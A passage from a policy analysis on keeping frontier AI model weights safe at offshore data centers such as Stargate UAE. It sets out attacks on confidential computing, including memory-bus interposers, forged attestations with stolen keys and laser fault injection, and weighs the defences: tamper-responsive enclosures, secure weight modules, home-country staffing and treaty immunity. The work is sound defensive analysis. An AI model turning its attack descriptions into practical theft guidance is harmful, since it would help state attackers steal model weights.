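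The encryption also lacks freshness, a guarantee that the data is the latest version. DDRop blocks some writes to memory, so the old contents remain. They still decrypt correctly, and the processor continues as if the writes had succeeded.

Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, encrypted data differently on every write but protected only up to 512 megabytes. Intel dropped this stronger method in the server version so that it could protect up to a terabyte. Wilke's doctoral thesis at the University of Lübeck examined the industry's move toward deterministic encryption, which lacks this variation between writes, as a weakness in the current generation of hardware.

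Intel says it never promised protection against attackers with physical access and won't list the 2025 attacks in the public catalog of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) applies the same position to DDR5 systems, including its Xeon 6 processors. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for mitigation.

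Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on its newer processors, that helps detect the kind of address redirection used in Battering RAM. It would not stop a device that only reads memory traffic. A developer that equips a site today should therefore expect this weakness to remain until it replaces the servers.

### What a stolen attestation key can do

A host that extracts the attestation key from one server can obtain the whole model, while reading protected memory yields only what that machine holds at the time. The host uses the attestation key to sign a false report that the approved program is running inside a protected virtual machine, then sends the report and its own public key to the key server in California. Because the signature is valid, the key server returns the decryption key for the weights. The host then decrypts a copy of the encrypted weights, which the local operator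 already stores.

The attack doesn't require anyone to open an accelerator or enter the building by force. The site continues to run normally, and the developer's log shows one more approved request.

Chuang and colleagues did something close to this with commercial software from Phala. They signed false reports with the stolen key and presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Applications that were supposed to run on protected GPUs passed the check while running without protection. An accelerator's signature is therefore not much help if an attacker can forge the processor's reports about the rest of the system.

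A related flaw lets attackers without a stolen key divert a connection meant for a genuine protected server to a compromised one. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. Attestation verifies the software but not the server's location. Meta's AI service for WhatsApp was among the systems affected.

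Some attacks can be carried out with software alone. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that ETH Zurich researchers forged AMD attestations by altering the motherboard's firmware, which the operator controls. The attack worked every time, and AMD has issued updates. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the root secret from which an older AMD processor, EPYC Milan, derives its attestation keys. Anyone who stole that secret could probably forge attestations that the machine had received updates it never got.

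The developer's best available response is to accept only chips it has registered. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that an organization issue a certificate for each of its processors, tied to the chip's unique number. In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The developer could also cancel a certificate at once instead of waiting for Intel or AMD to do so. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors.

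With such a list, the host could no longer use a key from a server it had bought on the open market and would have to tamper with one of the developer's own servers. Sakurai assumes that attackers can't reach those servers, and leaves physical security and procurement to the organization. At an offshore site, the host could get physical access to a registered server in customs, during repairs or after a fire.

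Fitting an interposer normally requires switching the server off, and the server must then request the key again from California. This gives the developer another chance to detect tampering by the host. The developer could withhold the key until trusted staff have inspected the inside of the server, although it could hardly do this for every server after a site-wide power cut.

### Whether accelerators are better protected

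An accelerator's working memory is harder to reach. It is stacked inside the same package as the processor and connected by thousands of microscopic wires, so there is no slot for an interposer. No published attack has read a data center accelerator's working memory by tapping those wires.

An attacker who did reach the wires might find the weights unencrypted. *CloakLM* (2026) says that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips leave them that way because encryption would slow every calculation too much, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Blackwell does encrypt its memory. The researchers behind the second paper could not test a Blackwell chip in confidential mode.

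A thief would probably target the CPU first, because in current systems the virtual machine there decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator. An attacker who takes control of that virtual machine, as the DDRop attack does on Intel's TDX, could copy the weights before they reach the better-protected accelerator. Many Blackwell servers use Intel processors. In 2024, an attack called HyperTheft extracted model weights, not just keys, by watching encrypted memory, according to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

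This is one reason the draft SL5 standard calls for accelerators that can protect themselves without the CPU. Thiergart and colleagues also want tamper protection around the computing cores and the accelerator's memory, where data must be unencrypted.

### What a laboratory can do to an opened chip

The RP2350, a small control chip from Raspberry Pi, has several defenses against tampering, including a way for its owner to permanently disable debugging and a detector for the voltage changes that attackers often use to make chips malfunction. Hackaday's *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* (2026) describes how the security team at Ledger, which makes devices that store cryptocurrency keys, defeated these defenses. The team opened one chip and used a microscope to find the part that controls debugging. It then shone an infrared laser through the back of another chip to turn debugging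 back on, and read out a 128-bit secret that the makers had hidden there as a challenge.

An AI accelerator is a much harder target than the RP2350. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors, which are far smaller than the RP2350's, and nobody outside Nvidia has a full plan of the chip. But chip makers routinely open their own products and look for faults with lasers, ion beams and tiny probes. Governments could buy these tools or hire people who know how to use them.

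States keep secret what they have achieved with such tools. RAND's experts gave a top-priority state operation a 40 to 60 percent chance of breaking into protected hardware, but they had no public case to test this estimate against. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* notes that attacks on memory are generally easier to carry out than fault injection, the method Ledger's team used. A state would therefore probably try the memory slots first.

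An attacker with the $1 billion budget of a top-priority operation could afford to practice on real chips. At roughly $3 million for a rack of 72, ruining 1,000 chips would cost about $42 million, or 4 percent of that budget. The UAE can now import advanced chips in bulk, so it could practice on chips it owns.

The weights disappear from an accelerator's memory soon after the power goes off, so a chip carried to a laboratory no longer holds the model when it arrives. The chip's permanent identity key survives. A technician could use that key to build a fake machine that passes as genuine, but only if the developer hasn't noticed that the chip is missing.

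### Enclosures that erase their keys

Tamper evidence shows that someone has opened a device, which helps investigators afterward but does not recover anything stolen. Tamper response erases the device's secrets when someone opens it.

Small security modules have long used both. Banks and certificate authorities keep their most important keys in these modules, and the US government certifies them under FIPS 140-3, a standard with four levels.

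| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial parts, with no special protection |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases unprotected keys when someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, immediate erasure, and protection against abnormal temperatures, voltages and induced faults |

Thiergart and colleagues require at least Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between SL5 buildings. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, point out that the standard's designers did not explicitly have state attackers in mind. Even Level 4 is therefore a starting point, and it applies to devices far smaller and cooler than an AI server.

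A developer could put its key server in a certified module of this kind now. That would protect the keys, but the weights still have to reach the accelerators. Protecting the weights there requires building a similar enclosure around each chip, server or rack.

A Blackwell chip should be able to erase the weights in about 24 milliseconds, since it has about 190 gigabytes of working memory to overwrite and can write roughly 8 terabytes a second. The enclosure would need a small internal power reserve in case the attacker cut the electricity first.

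Heat is a harder problem. A small security module can be sealed in solid resin, but a Blackwell chip gives off about a kilowatt through roughly 16 square centimeters of silicon. A plastic sensing film a tenth of a millimeter thick between the chip and its cooling plate would make the chip about 200 degrees Celsius hotter. The film therefore has to enclose both the chip and the cooling plate, with the coolant pipes passing through it. A 120-kilowatt rack needs about 170 liters of water a minute if the water warms by 10 degrees, and designers would have to stop an attacker from pushing a probe through the pipes that carry it.

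The need for repairs affects whether to seal whole racks or individual servers. If 5 percent of servers fail each year, a rack of 18 would need opening almost once a year on average, and each time all 72 accelerators would lose their keys. Trusted staff would then have to inspect the rack, reseal it and reload the model. Sealing each server separately would let the others keep running when one is opened. But if nobody can repair a sealed server, a gigawatt site would scrap about 6,250 a year, worth roughly $1 billion. Leaving failed servers switched off until a yearly overhaul would be cheaper, but the site would lose some capacity.

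The number of false alarms grows with the number of enclosures. If each of 125,000 sealed servers had one every ten years, the site would have 34 a day. For the site to have only one a week, each server would have to run for about 2,400 years between false alarms. If an alarm erases only the model's key, the developer can resend the key after an inspection. If it also destroys the chip's identity, the server becomes scrap, and losing 34 servers a day would cost about $2 billion a year.

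The host could set off false alarms by shaking the building with nearby construction or letting the coolant get too warm, then wait for the developer to make the sensors less sensitive. If real break-in attempts trigger one or two alarms a month, nobody is likely to pick them out from a thousand false ones.

### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues propose a more radical design called a secure weight module (SWM), a sealed device that would hold the model and do all the calculations itself. Users could send requests and get answers, but the device would have no command for reading the weights. The experts they consulted ranked SWMs eighth among priorities for AI security, four places below confidential computing.

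The main benefit of an SWM is simplicity. Even the best current systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. An SWM would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions, so Fabricked and similar attacks would have much less to exploit. Its chip would keep the weights in a write-once store, separate from the area for inputs and answers. Fixed connections would prevent weights from moving into that area, and an independent monitor would raise a fault if the chip did anything unexpected. Because the device does so little, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its critical parts work as intended.

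The same restrictions limit the proposed chip's use. It only runs finished models, so a site in the Gulf could not use it for training. Someone must also create the keys and replace them when necessary, and firmware updates must not introduce security flaws. Customers could still use the model's answers to train a rival, a method called distillation. A host country whose agencies are large customers might get much of what it wanted that way. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning less detailed answers, adding noise and watching for suspicious queries, but they describe the problem as unsolved for many uses.

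No such device exists yet. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop. If work had started when the proposal appeared in July 2026, it would finish between early 2028 and mid-2030. The complete module is probably several years from production. To meet the Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029, it would have to arrive at the early end of those estimates. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a performance loss below 10 percent, which can't be tested until a module is built.

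### What would stop a patient host

The hardest case is a host that has seized the site, owns spare units to practice on and has no reason to fear arrest. The table also covers the easier case of an attacker with secret access for a few minutes or hours. Both assessments are judgments, because nobody has publicly tested any of the protections against a state.

| Protection | Brief secret access | Seizure, with years to work |
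|---|---|---|
| Today's confidential computing | Fails if the host also controls the server's software | Fails for any machine still holding weights |
| The same, with a list of approved chips | Fails if the host tampers with a listed server | Protects stored files once the developer cancels the list, but not loaded weights |
| Tamper-evident seals | Reveal the attack later, if someone checks | No protection |
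| Sealed servers that erase their keys | Probably hold | Doubtful, because the host can try thousands of them |
| Sealed servers that also erase themselves without hourly approval from home | Probably hold | May hold, if breaking in takes longer than an hour |
| Secure weight module with the same timer | Probably the strongest | May hold, with fewer flaws to exploit |

An enclosure that almost always works can still fail against a host that can attack thousands of servers. Suppose soldiers seize a 200-megawatt site while 25,000 sealed servers hold parts of a one-terabyte model, and one break-in attempt in a thousand succeeds. If the host tries every server, it can expect about 25 successes, and two could be enough to assemble the model. To keep the chance of even one success below 1 percent, the success rate per attempt would have to be below one in 2.5 million.

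A timer improves the defender's odds because the host no longer has years to attack. If each server erases its weights after an hour without approval from California, and 50 teams make four attempts each in that hour, the host gets 200 attempts. Its chance of at least one success is then about 18 percent, and breaking into one server would give it only part of the model. The timer has to be inside the sealed enclosure and have its own clock, or the host could stop it.

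Practice helps the host here too. A host that has spent years opening identical units may succeed far more often than once in a thousand attempts, and may have learned to do it in minutes. The maker could sell sealed modules only to AI developers and account for every unit, which would at least leave the host without its own supply to practice on. This wouldn't work for commercial accelerators, because the host can buy them.

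The first phase of Stargate UAE will run on hardware without tamper response until about 2031 if its chips last five years, as assumed above, and the developer does not replace the machines early.

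## Operation by the home country: its staff, sealed areas and legal immunity

Until chips are secure against someone who opens the server, a developer has to keep the host country's people away from the servers. The second main remedy does this by putting the home country in charge of the site. American companies would own and run the data center, and Americans would staff and guard it. In the strongest version, a treaty would also bar the host country's police from entering without consent, as at an embassy.

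### What each layer takes away from the host

A site can be American in some of these respects and Emirati in others.

| Layer | Host power it removes | Host power it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership by a home-country company | Influence as landlord, shareholder or partner | Permits, expropriation, police entry |
| Operation by a home-country company | Ordering a local operator to load altered software | Orders to the company's local subsidiary; control of power, water and cables |
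| Home-country staff | Pressure through families, careers and residence permits | Visas, border searches, arrest |
| Home-country guards | A local guard who looks away | Limits on weapons; guards must give way to the police |
| Legal immunity for the ground | Searches, inspections and seizure under local law | Utilities, neighboring land, airspace, customs, and plain force |

Foreign ownership alone gives a data center little legal protection, because local law applies to a foreign company's building as it does to any other. A government owner would have somewhat more protection, because courts in many countries won't seize a foreign state's property unless the state uses it commercially. But selling AI services to Emirati banks is commercial use, so even a site owned by the US government might lose this protection unless it did only government work.

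Who operates the servers matters more, because the cheap attacks on server memory, such as TEE.fail and DDRop, also require control of the server's operating system, which the operator has. If the operator is American, the host country has to gain that control by hacking the operator, recruiting one of its administrators or serving an order on its local subsidiary.

Stargate UAE has this second layer, at least on paper. When the Commerce Department announced the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, it said that American companies would operate the data centers. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the Stargate cluster, which G42 is building. The partners do not appear to have disclosed who will employ the technicians, hire the guards or own the chips, and there is no publicly known agreement giving the site special legal status.

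American policy could weaken the first layer. In *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, Mollman (2026) reports that the president singled out a proposed data center in Finland. Finland is a NATO ally, so the threat did not distinguish between safer and riskier hosts. A tax on American owners would make it cheaper for them to rent from a local owner than to build, and tenants usually have less say over how a site is operated and guarded.

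### Microsoft's vault within a vault

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the company's 2024 idea for walling off weights a "vault within a vault," according to Free Malaysia Today. Microsoft would separate the part of a data center that held the AI chips and weights and bar most of the people who work in the building from entering it.

This is close to the Weight Enclaves in the draft SL5 standard. It also makes strict rules much easier to follow, because they would apply only to the machines that hold the most valuable model. The table assumes an inner vault of 100 Blackwell racks and makes the same assumptions about power, failures and prices as the earlier estimates for a gigawatt site.

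| | Vault of 100 racks | Whole 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 7,200 | 500,000 |
| Power | 14 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Cost | $300 million for the racks | $30 billion |
| Servers and transceivers replaced each day | 2 or 3 | 180 |
| Diesel for one week | 17 tanker trucks | 1,200 tanker trucks |
| Cost of a day without power | $240,000 | $16 million |

One of these racks has enough fast memory for 13 copies of a one-terabyte model, so the vault could serve many users at once. A small American crew could do every repair inside it, and the rest of the campus could run weaker models under looser rules. But the vault would be too small to train a frontier model, and a developer that wanted to offer its best model to a whole region might need several vaults.

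A vault remains exposed to whoever controls the building around it. G42 or another local company could still supply its electricity and cooling, and firefighters would have to pass through the outer building to reach it.

Microsoft also relied on its contract with G42, which let it impose financial penalties, enforce them through arbitration in London rather than in Emirati courts, and seize G42's assets in many countries. Smith took a seat on G42's board. These arrangements give a company good reasons to comply, but they would be a poor remedy if weights were stolen. Microsoft would have to prove that G42 had broken the contract, and copying a file may leave no evidence. The UAE government was not a party to the contract, so a ministry that took the weights would owe nothing under it. At the time, no agreement between the US and UAE governments covered the transfer of sensitive technology.

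### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

The two governments have since filled part of that gap. Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, G42's cloud division, told an American security conference that the UAE had signed an intergovernmental assurance agreement. G42 then designed what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, with advice from the US government and Microsoft. According to The National, he described a physical part, which addresses the risk of diversion, and a "logical security component," which covers access to the systems.

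Diversion means that chips, or the computing power they provide, reach someone the United States wants to exclude, usually in China. An inspector can check for it by counting the chips and asking who the customers are. Stealing weights changes neither the chips nor the customer list, so a site could pass this inspection even after a model was stolen.

The control of access to systems could protect weights too. It would help a great deal if it kept G42's own administrators and the Emirati security services out of an American developer's machines, but it doesn't address the host if it stops only Chinese customers and outside hackers. The agreement's text does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whom it excludes. Al Kaissi called the arrangement the "gold standard" and said the State Department had used the phrase as well, but he runs the company that has to comply with it.

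An agreement between governments still has an advantage over Microsoft's contract. If the UAE government breaks a promise to the United States, Washington can respond through chip exports, arms sales or diplomacy without having to convince an arbitrator. This strengthens deterrence mainly by increasing the penalty the host would face if caught, and has much less effect on the chance of catching it.

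### American rules on chips and weights

The United States briefly regulated the storage of AI model weights abroad. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which added a control on models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers kept the weights private. American and closely allied companies could store such weights in much of the world if they met security standards.

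The compliance date was May 15, 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, but nobody ever had to comply because BIS announced on May 13 that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule formally abolished it on November 19, 2026 and, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), also removed the export classification for weights. American law is now roughly where it was when Smith spoke in 2024, with no export restriction written for models. A developer that wants to send its best model to Abu Dhabi can largely decide for itself how to protect it.

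Washington has meanwhile rewritten its rules on chips for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the official text of a July rule, moves the country into the export group of America's closest partners. Advanced chips still need a license, except when every recipient is on an approved list. The list has three parts:

- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
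- G42 and Core42, until April 6, 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries. Anthropic is not on the list.

The rule contains nothing about model weights, but parts of it help protect them. The eight American companies may import security equipment such as thermal cameras without individual licenses, so they don't have to buy it locally. BIS also has an export control officer in the country who works with Emirati authorities, although the officer's job is to look for diverted goods.

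Another part of the July rule makes theft easier by letting the Emirati armed forces buy chips to practice on. The rule also gives up some American influence over G42, because officials can attach security conditions to shipments that need a license, and G42 can now buy without one.

The April deadline could restore that influence. If G42 and Core42 do not become American companies by then, they have to apply for renewed approval. The Commerce Secretary would decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The procedure seems to allow the officials to ask for protection of weights in return for approval.

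It is unclear what becoming a US company involves. EnterpriseAM found that American export control experts had never seen such a clause and did not know how G42 could satisfy it. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake. It might also put its most sensitive operations under a separate American board. Incorporation alone would not change who can enter the building. A separate board that controlled the operators and their software would protect the weights much better.

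G42 has a commercial reason to resist because it sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want to keep their data beyond the reach of American law. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming American would "fatally compromise" that pitch. June Park, a political economist, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its present status rather than restructure the companies, according to an earlier EnterpriseAM report.

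### The November restrictions and the partners' pledge

The November 2026 rule is about Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. BIS (2026) said it was meant to close a way around existing limits on shipping the chips to China. Exporters now need a license to supply any data center that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance," the measure American export rules use for chips. A Blackwell chip has about 40,000 units, so the threshold is roughly 300 chips, or four racks.

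Four racks are a tiny share of a gigawatt site, but a single hostile tenant in the wrong room could steal the weights. The rule also exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, so a Chinese social media company could rent a large hall on the same campus for that purpose.

The most useful provision for protecting weights is probably the requirement that chip sellers find out from a foreign data center whether any of its customers are under Chinese ownership or control. If the data center can't or won't provide this information, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. Shah and Feldman wanted developers to know who else was in the building, but the information goes to the chip seller, not to developers there.

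These rules could change again soon. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department made the unusual announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the government. Because the rules have already changed this much in two years, a developer shouldn't base the design of a building it will use for five or more years on them.

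On November 15, the United States and nine partners signed a joint declaration in San Francisco. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), they promised to work together against the theft or smuggling of AI technologies that could pose significant national security risks. The partners are Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. Sensitive technology under the declaration includes software and knowledge, so weights would probably count.

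The declaration is mainly a promise to act against outsiders. It would make stealing weights embarrassing for a signatory, but no penalties or inspections have been announced. The signatories plan five working groups, and The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* lists one on security and resilience and another on safe harbors and supply chain security hubs. A secure hub where American staff attended customs inspections and resealed the crates would fix a weakness of offshore sites, but so far such hubs appear only in the working group's name.

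### What legal immunity would add

Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, an embassy's premises are inviolable. The host country's officials may not enter without the consent of the head of the mission, and may not search or seize what is inside. The host must protect the building from intruders. The convention makes no exception for fires, whereas the parallel convention on consulates lets the host assume consent when a fire or other disaster requires prompt action.

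A developer can't simply put its servers in an embassy. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations forbids using a mission's premises in ways incompatible with the mission's functions, which do not include selling AI services. The mission's immunity also belongs to the sending state, so a company would have it only under a separate treaty.

Estonia agreed on such a treaty with Luxembourg in 2017 for its own data. Since 2019 it has kept copies of core government databases in a Luxembourg data center, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter the Estonian area without Estonia's approval, according to EnterpriseAM. This "data embassy" shows that a government will sometimes give up its power to search a server room. But it is small, it holds another state's records rather than a company's product, and both countries are members of the EU and NATO.

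Gulf governments are interested in data embassies, mainly to keep their own data safe abroad, but none has one yet. Jesse Marks, who runs a consultancy on the region, told EnterpriseAM that it is "a big ask" for a country to accept workloads it can't see on its own territory. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, thinks progress will depend on reciprocity. That suggests a possible bargain in which the United States protects an Emirati government data center on American soil and gets a sealed American vault in Abu Dhabi in return.

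Saudi Arabia has proposed going further. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three types of hub. A foreign government could run a "private" hub for its own use, with immunities set by treaty. In an "extended" hub, a company would serve customers under a foreign country's law. In a "virtual" hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would hold customers' data under the law of a foreign state the customers chose.

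The extended hub is the closest match for an American developer. It could stop a Saudi court from ordering the developer to hand over data, because American law would decide such questions. But applying American law to the data would not by itself keep the police out of the building. The developer would also need the kind of immunity that the draft offers to governments.

Legal immunity for the site also doesn't protect everyone who works there. Accredited diplomats can't be arrested, but ordinary technicians can unless a treaty covers them separately. Even then, the host country could expel them one by one or refuse visas to their replacements.

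### When a host breaks the rule

Legal inviolability does not physically prevent a host country from entering a building. In November 1979, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran's new leaders backed them. The International Court of Justice ruled in May 1980 that Iran had broken its obligations, but the last hostages did not go home until January 1981. Embassy staff had shredded secret papers as the crowd broke in, but Iranians pieced many of them together and published them in a long series of volumes.

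Friendlier governments may face milder consequences for breaches. In April 2024, Ecuadorian police forced their way into Mexico's embassy in Quito and arrested Jorge Glas, a former vice president to whom Mexico had just granted asylum. Mexico broke off relations and went to the International Court of Justice, but Ecuador kept Glas in custody. A government that wanted a model's weights could make the same choice, and forcing it to return them would be even harder.

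Inviolability is more useful in normal times than after relations collapse, when the host has little left to lose. It removes the host's pretexts for entering the site. Otherwise, an intelligence officer could come in with the fire inspectors, and nobody could prove that the visit was more than an inspection. If the site is inviolable, any official who enters without consent breaks a treaty in front of witnesses, which raises the chance of detection in the deterrence formula from a few percent to near certainty.

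### Sites on the scale of a data center

The United States and other countries have operated large or very sensitive sites on foreign soil for more than a century. The table compares some of them with what a gigawatt site under home-country control would need.

| Site | Legal position | Scale | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg | Inviolable by treaty | A server room | A host may accept data it can't inspect |
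| US embassy in Baghdad | Inviolable | About 42 hectares, with its own power and water plants | An embassy can supply itself |
| Pine Gap, Australia | Australian soil, run jointly | Hundreds of staff | An ally can host top-secret work if it shares in it |
| Guantanamo Bay, Cuba | Leased, under US jurisdiction | 117 square kilometers | A base can outlast a hostile host |
| Panama Canal Zone, until 1979 | Under US administration | About 1,400 square kilometers | Home-country police and courts are possible, but provoke resentment |
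| Akkuyu nuclear plant, Turkey | Turkish soil and law | 4.8 gigawatts | A foreign state company can own and operate a site of this size |

The US naval base at Guantanamo is the best evidence that a site can become independent of the host's utilities. When Cuba cut off the base's water in 1964, the US Navy shipped water in and built a desalination plant, and the base has supplied its own water and electricity since. However, its harbor is under American control, so supplies don't have to pass through Cuban customs. It also has American troops and needs far less power than a gigawatt data center.

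The Akkuyu nuclear plant in Turkey is a precedent of the right size, but it has no legal immunity. Under a 2010 agreement between Russia and Turkey, the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom builds, owns and operates the plant, and Turkish regulators can inspect it. The two countries have kept this arrangement even though Turkey belongs to NATO. However, Rosatom is mostly protecting an investment, while an AI developer would be protecting secret weights that fit on a pocket-sized drive.

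The United States has also lost secret sites in a friendly country. In the 1970s, Americans ran two listening posts in northern Iran that monitored Soviet missile tests. Iran was then a close partner that bought American weapons and depended on American support, much as Gulf states do now. American operation worked well until the revolution of February 1979 changed the government, and the United States lost both posts soon after.

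No precedent in the table combines a gigawatt of power with immunity from the host. But the vault of 100 racks needs only 14 megawatts, which a large embassy compound or a small base could plausibly generate for itself. A treaty could make the vault inviolable and leave the rest of the campus under ordinary Emirati law. The host would then give up its police powers over a few rooms instead of a large industrial site.

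### The gaps that remain

The next table shows how home-country operation and confidential computing would each affect the powers the host still has, assuming the developer keeps its keys at home and accepts only registered chips.

| Gap | Home-country operation | Confidential computing | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Trusted staff can shut the site down in an orderly way | Files on the drives stay encrypted | The host decides how long the site runs |
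| Land | Guards patrol up to the fence | Encrypted links limit what a hidden device can read | Receivers outside the fence |
| Airspace | Staff can watch for drones but may not shoot them down | No protection | Drones overhead; the host can ground relief crews |
| Customs | Staff attend inspections and reseal crates | Keys go only to registered chips with approved software | A registered server with an added device |
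| Local labor | No local workers inside the vault | Local workers can't read the drives | Builders and utility workers outside it |
| Seizure | Someone loyal is next to the switch | Most keys are out of reach | Machines that are still running |

The host can also disrupt staffing by closing its airspace, as Turkey briefly did around Incirlik. If the Gulf site depends on crews who fly in every few weeks, a closure could leave a tired crew in place. The developer could keep a reserve crew in the compound, at extra cost.

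### What the two remedies achieve together

Home-country operation makes it harder for an attacker to open a server or control its software, and confidential computing means the attacker usually needs to do both. The developer can strengthen this protection by ensuring that nobody has both physical access to the servers and control of their software.

A rough calculation shows how much it could help to separate physical access from software control. Suppose the host has a 1 percent chance of recruiting any given employee, and that a gigawatt site has 160 server technicians and 20 administrators. If every employee could both open servers and control the software, the host would have an 84 percent chance of recruiting at least one thief. If only technicians could open servers and only administrators could control the software, the host would need one of each, and its chance would fall to about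 15 percent. In a small vault with 12 technicians and eight administrators, its chance would be less than 1 percent.

The percentages are invented, and they apply only if the host has to recruit people. The host could use a skilled hacker instead of the administrator, and a device fitted in customs instead of the technician. Against a host with help from China's intelligence services, the small vault would be less secure than the calculation suggests. It would still be much harder to steal from than a site where G42's staff had both kinds of access.

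Against a foreign state that gets no help from the host, the two remedies could make an offshore vault nearly as secure as a domestic one with the same equipment. The remaining disadvantages are mostly outside the building. American investigators can't work freely in the host country, and supplies pass through a foreign port.

A host government that seizes the data center may still not get the weights, because loyal staff can cut the power when soldiers arrive, leaving only encrypted files. To succeed, the soldiers would have to reach the control room before anyone reacted, keep the machines running and break into them before the hourly approval from the home country expired. This defense works even with today's hardware, but only for servers the host hasn't already compromised.

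People under pressure don't always manage to destroy secrets in time. In April 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan. The crew had less than an hour to destroy the secrets on board. They attacked equipment with an axe and poured coffee into it, but a later American review found that much had survived and that the crew had little training for the task. A data center crew would have an easier task, because one switch can clear the memory of a whole vault.

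Deciding to use the switch is the harder part. Hainan was clearly an emergency, but data center staff might face two policemen with a warrant that looks genuine. If a shutdown cost $16 million a day, a manager would probably call headquarters first and lose the time needed to act. Shutting down the vault would cost $240,000 a day, so the developer could tell its staff to cut the power whenever an official crossed the inner door without permission, and to investigate afterward.

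The remedies are much less effective at keeping the service running. Every protection that clears the memory also stops the model, so a host country that only wants to interrupt the developer can do so by sending police to the site. Such an interruption is acceptable under RAND's definition of SL5 but not under the draft standard, which also covers sabotage. A developer can compensate by keeping a second vault in another country. Its racks would cost about $300 million, or 1 percent of the reported cost of Stargate UAE's gigawatt.
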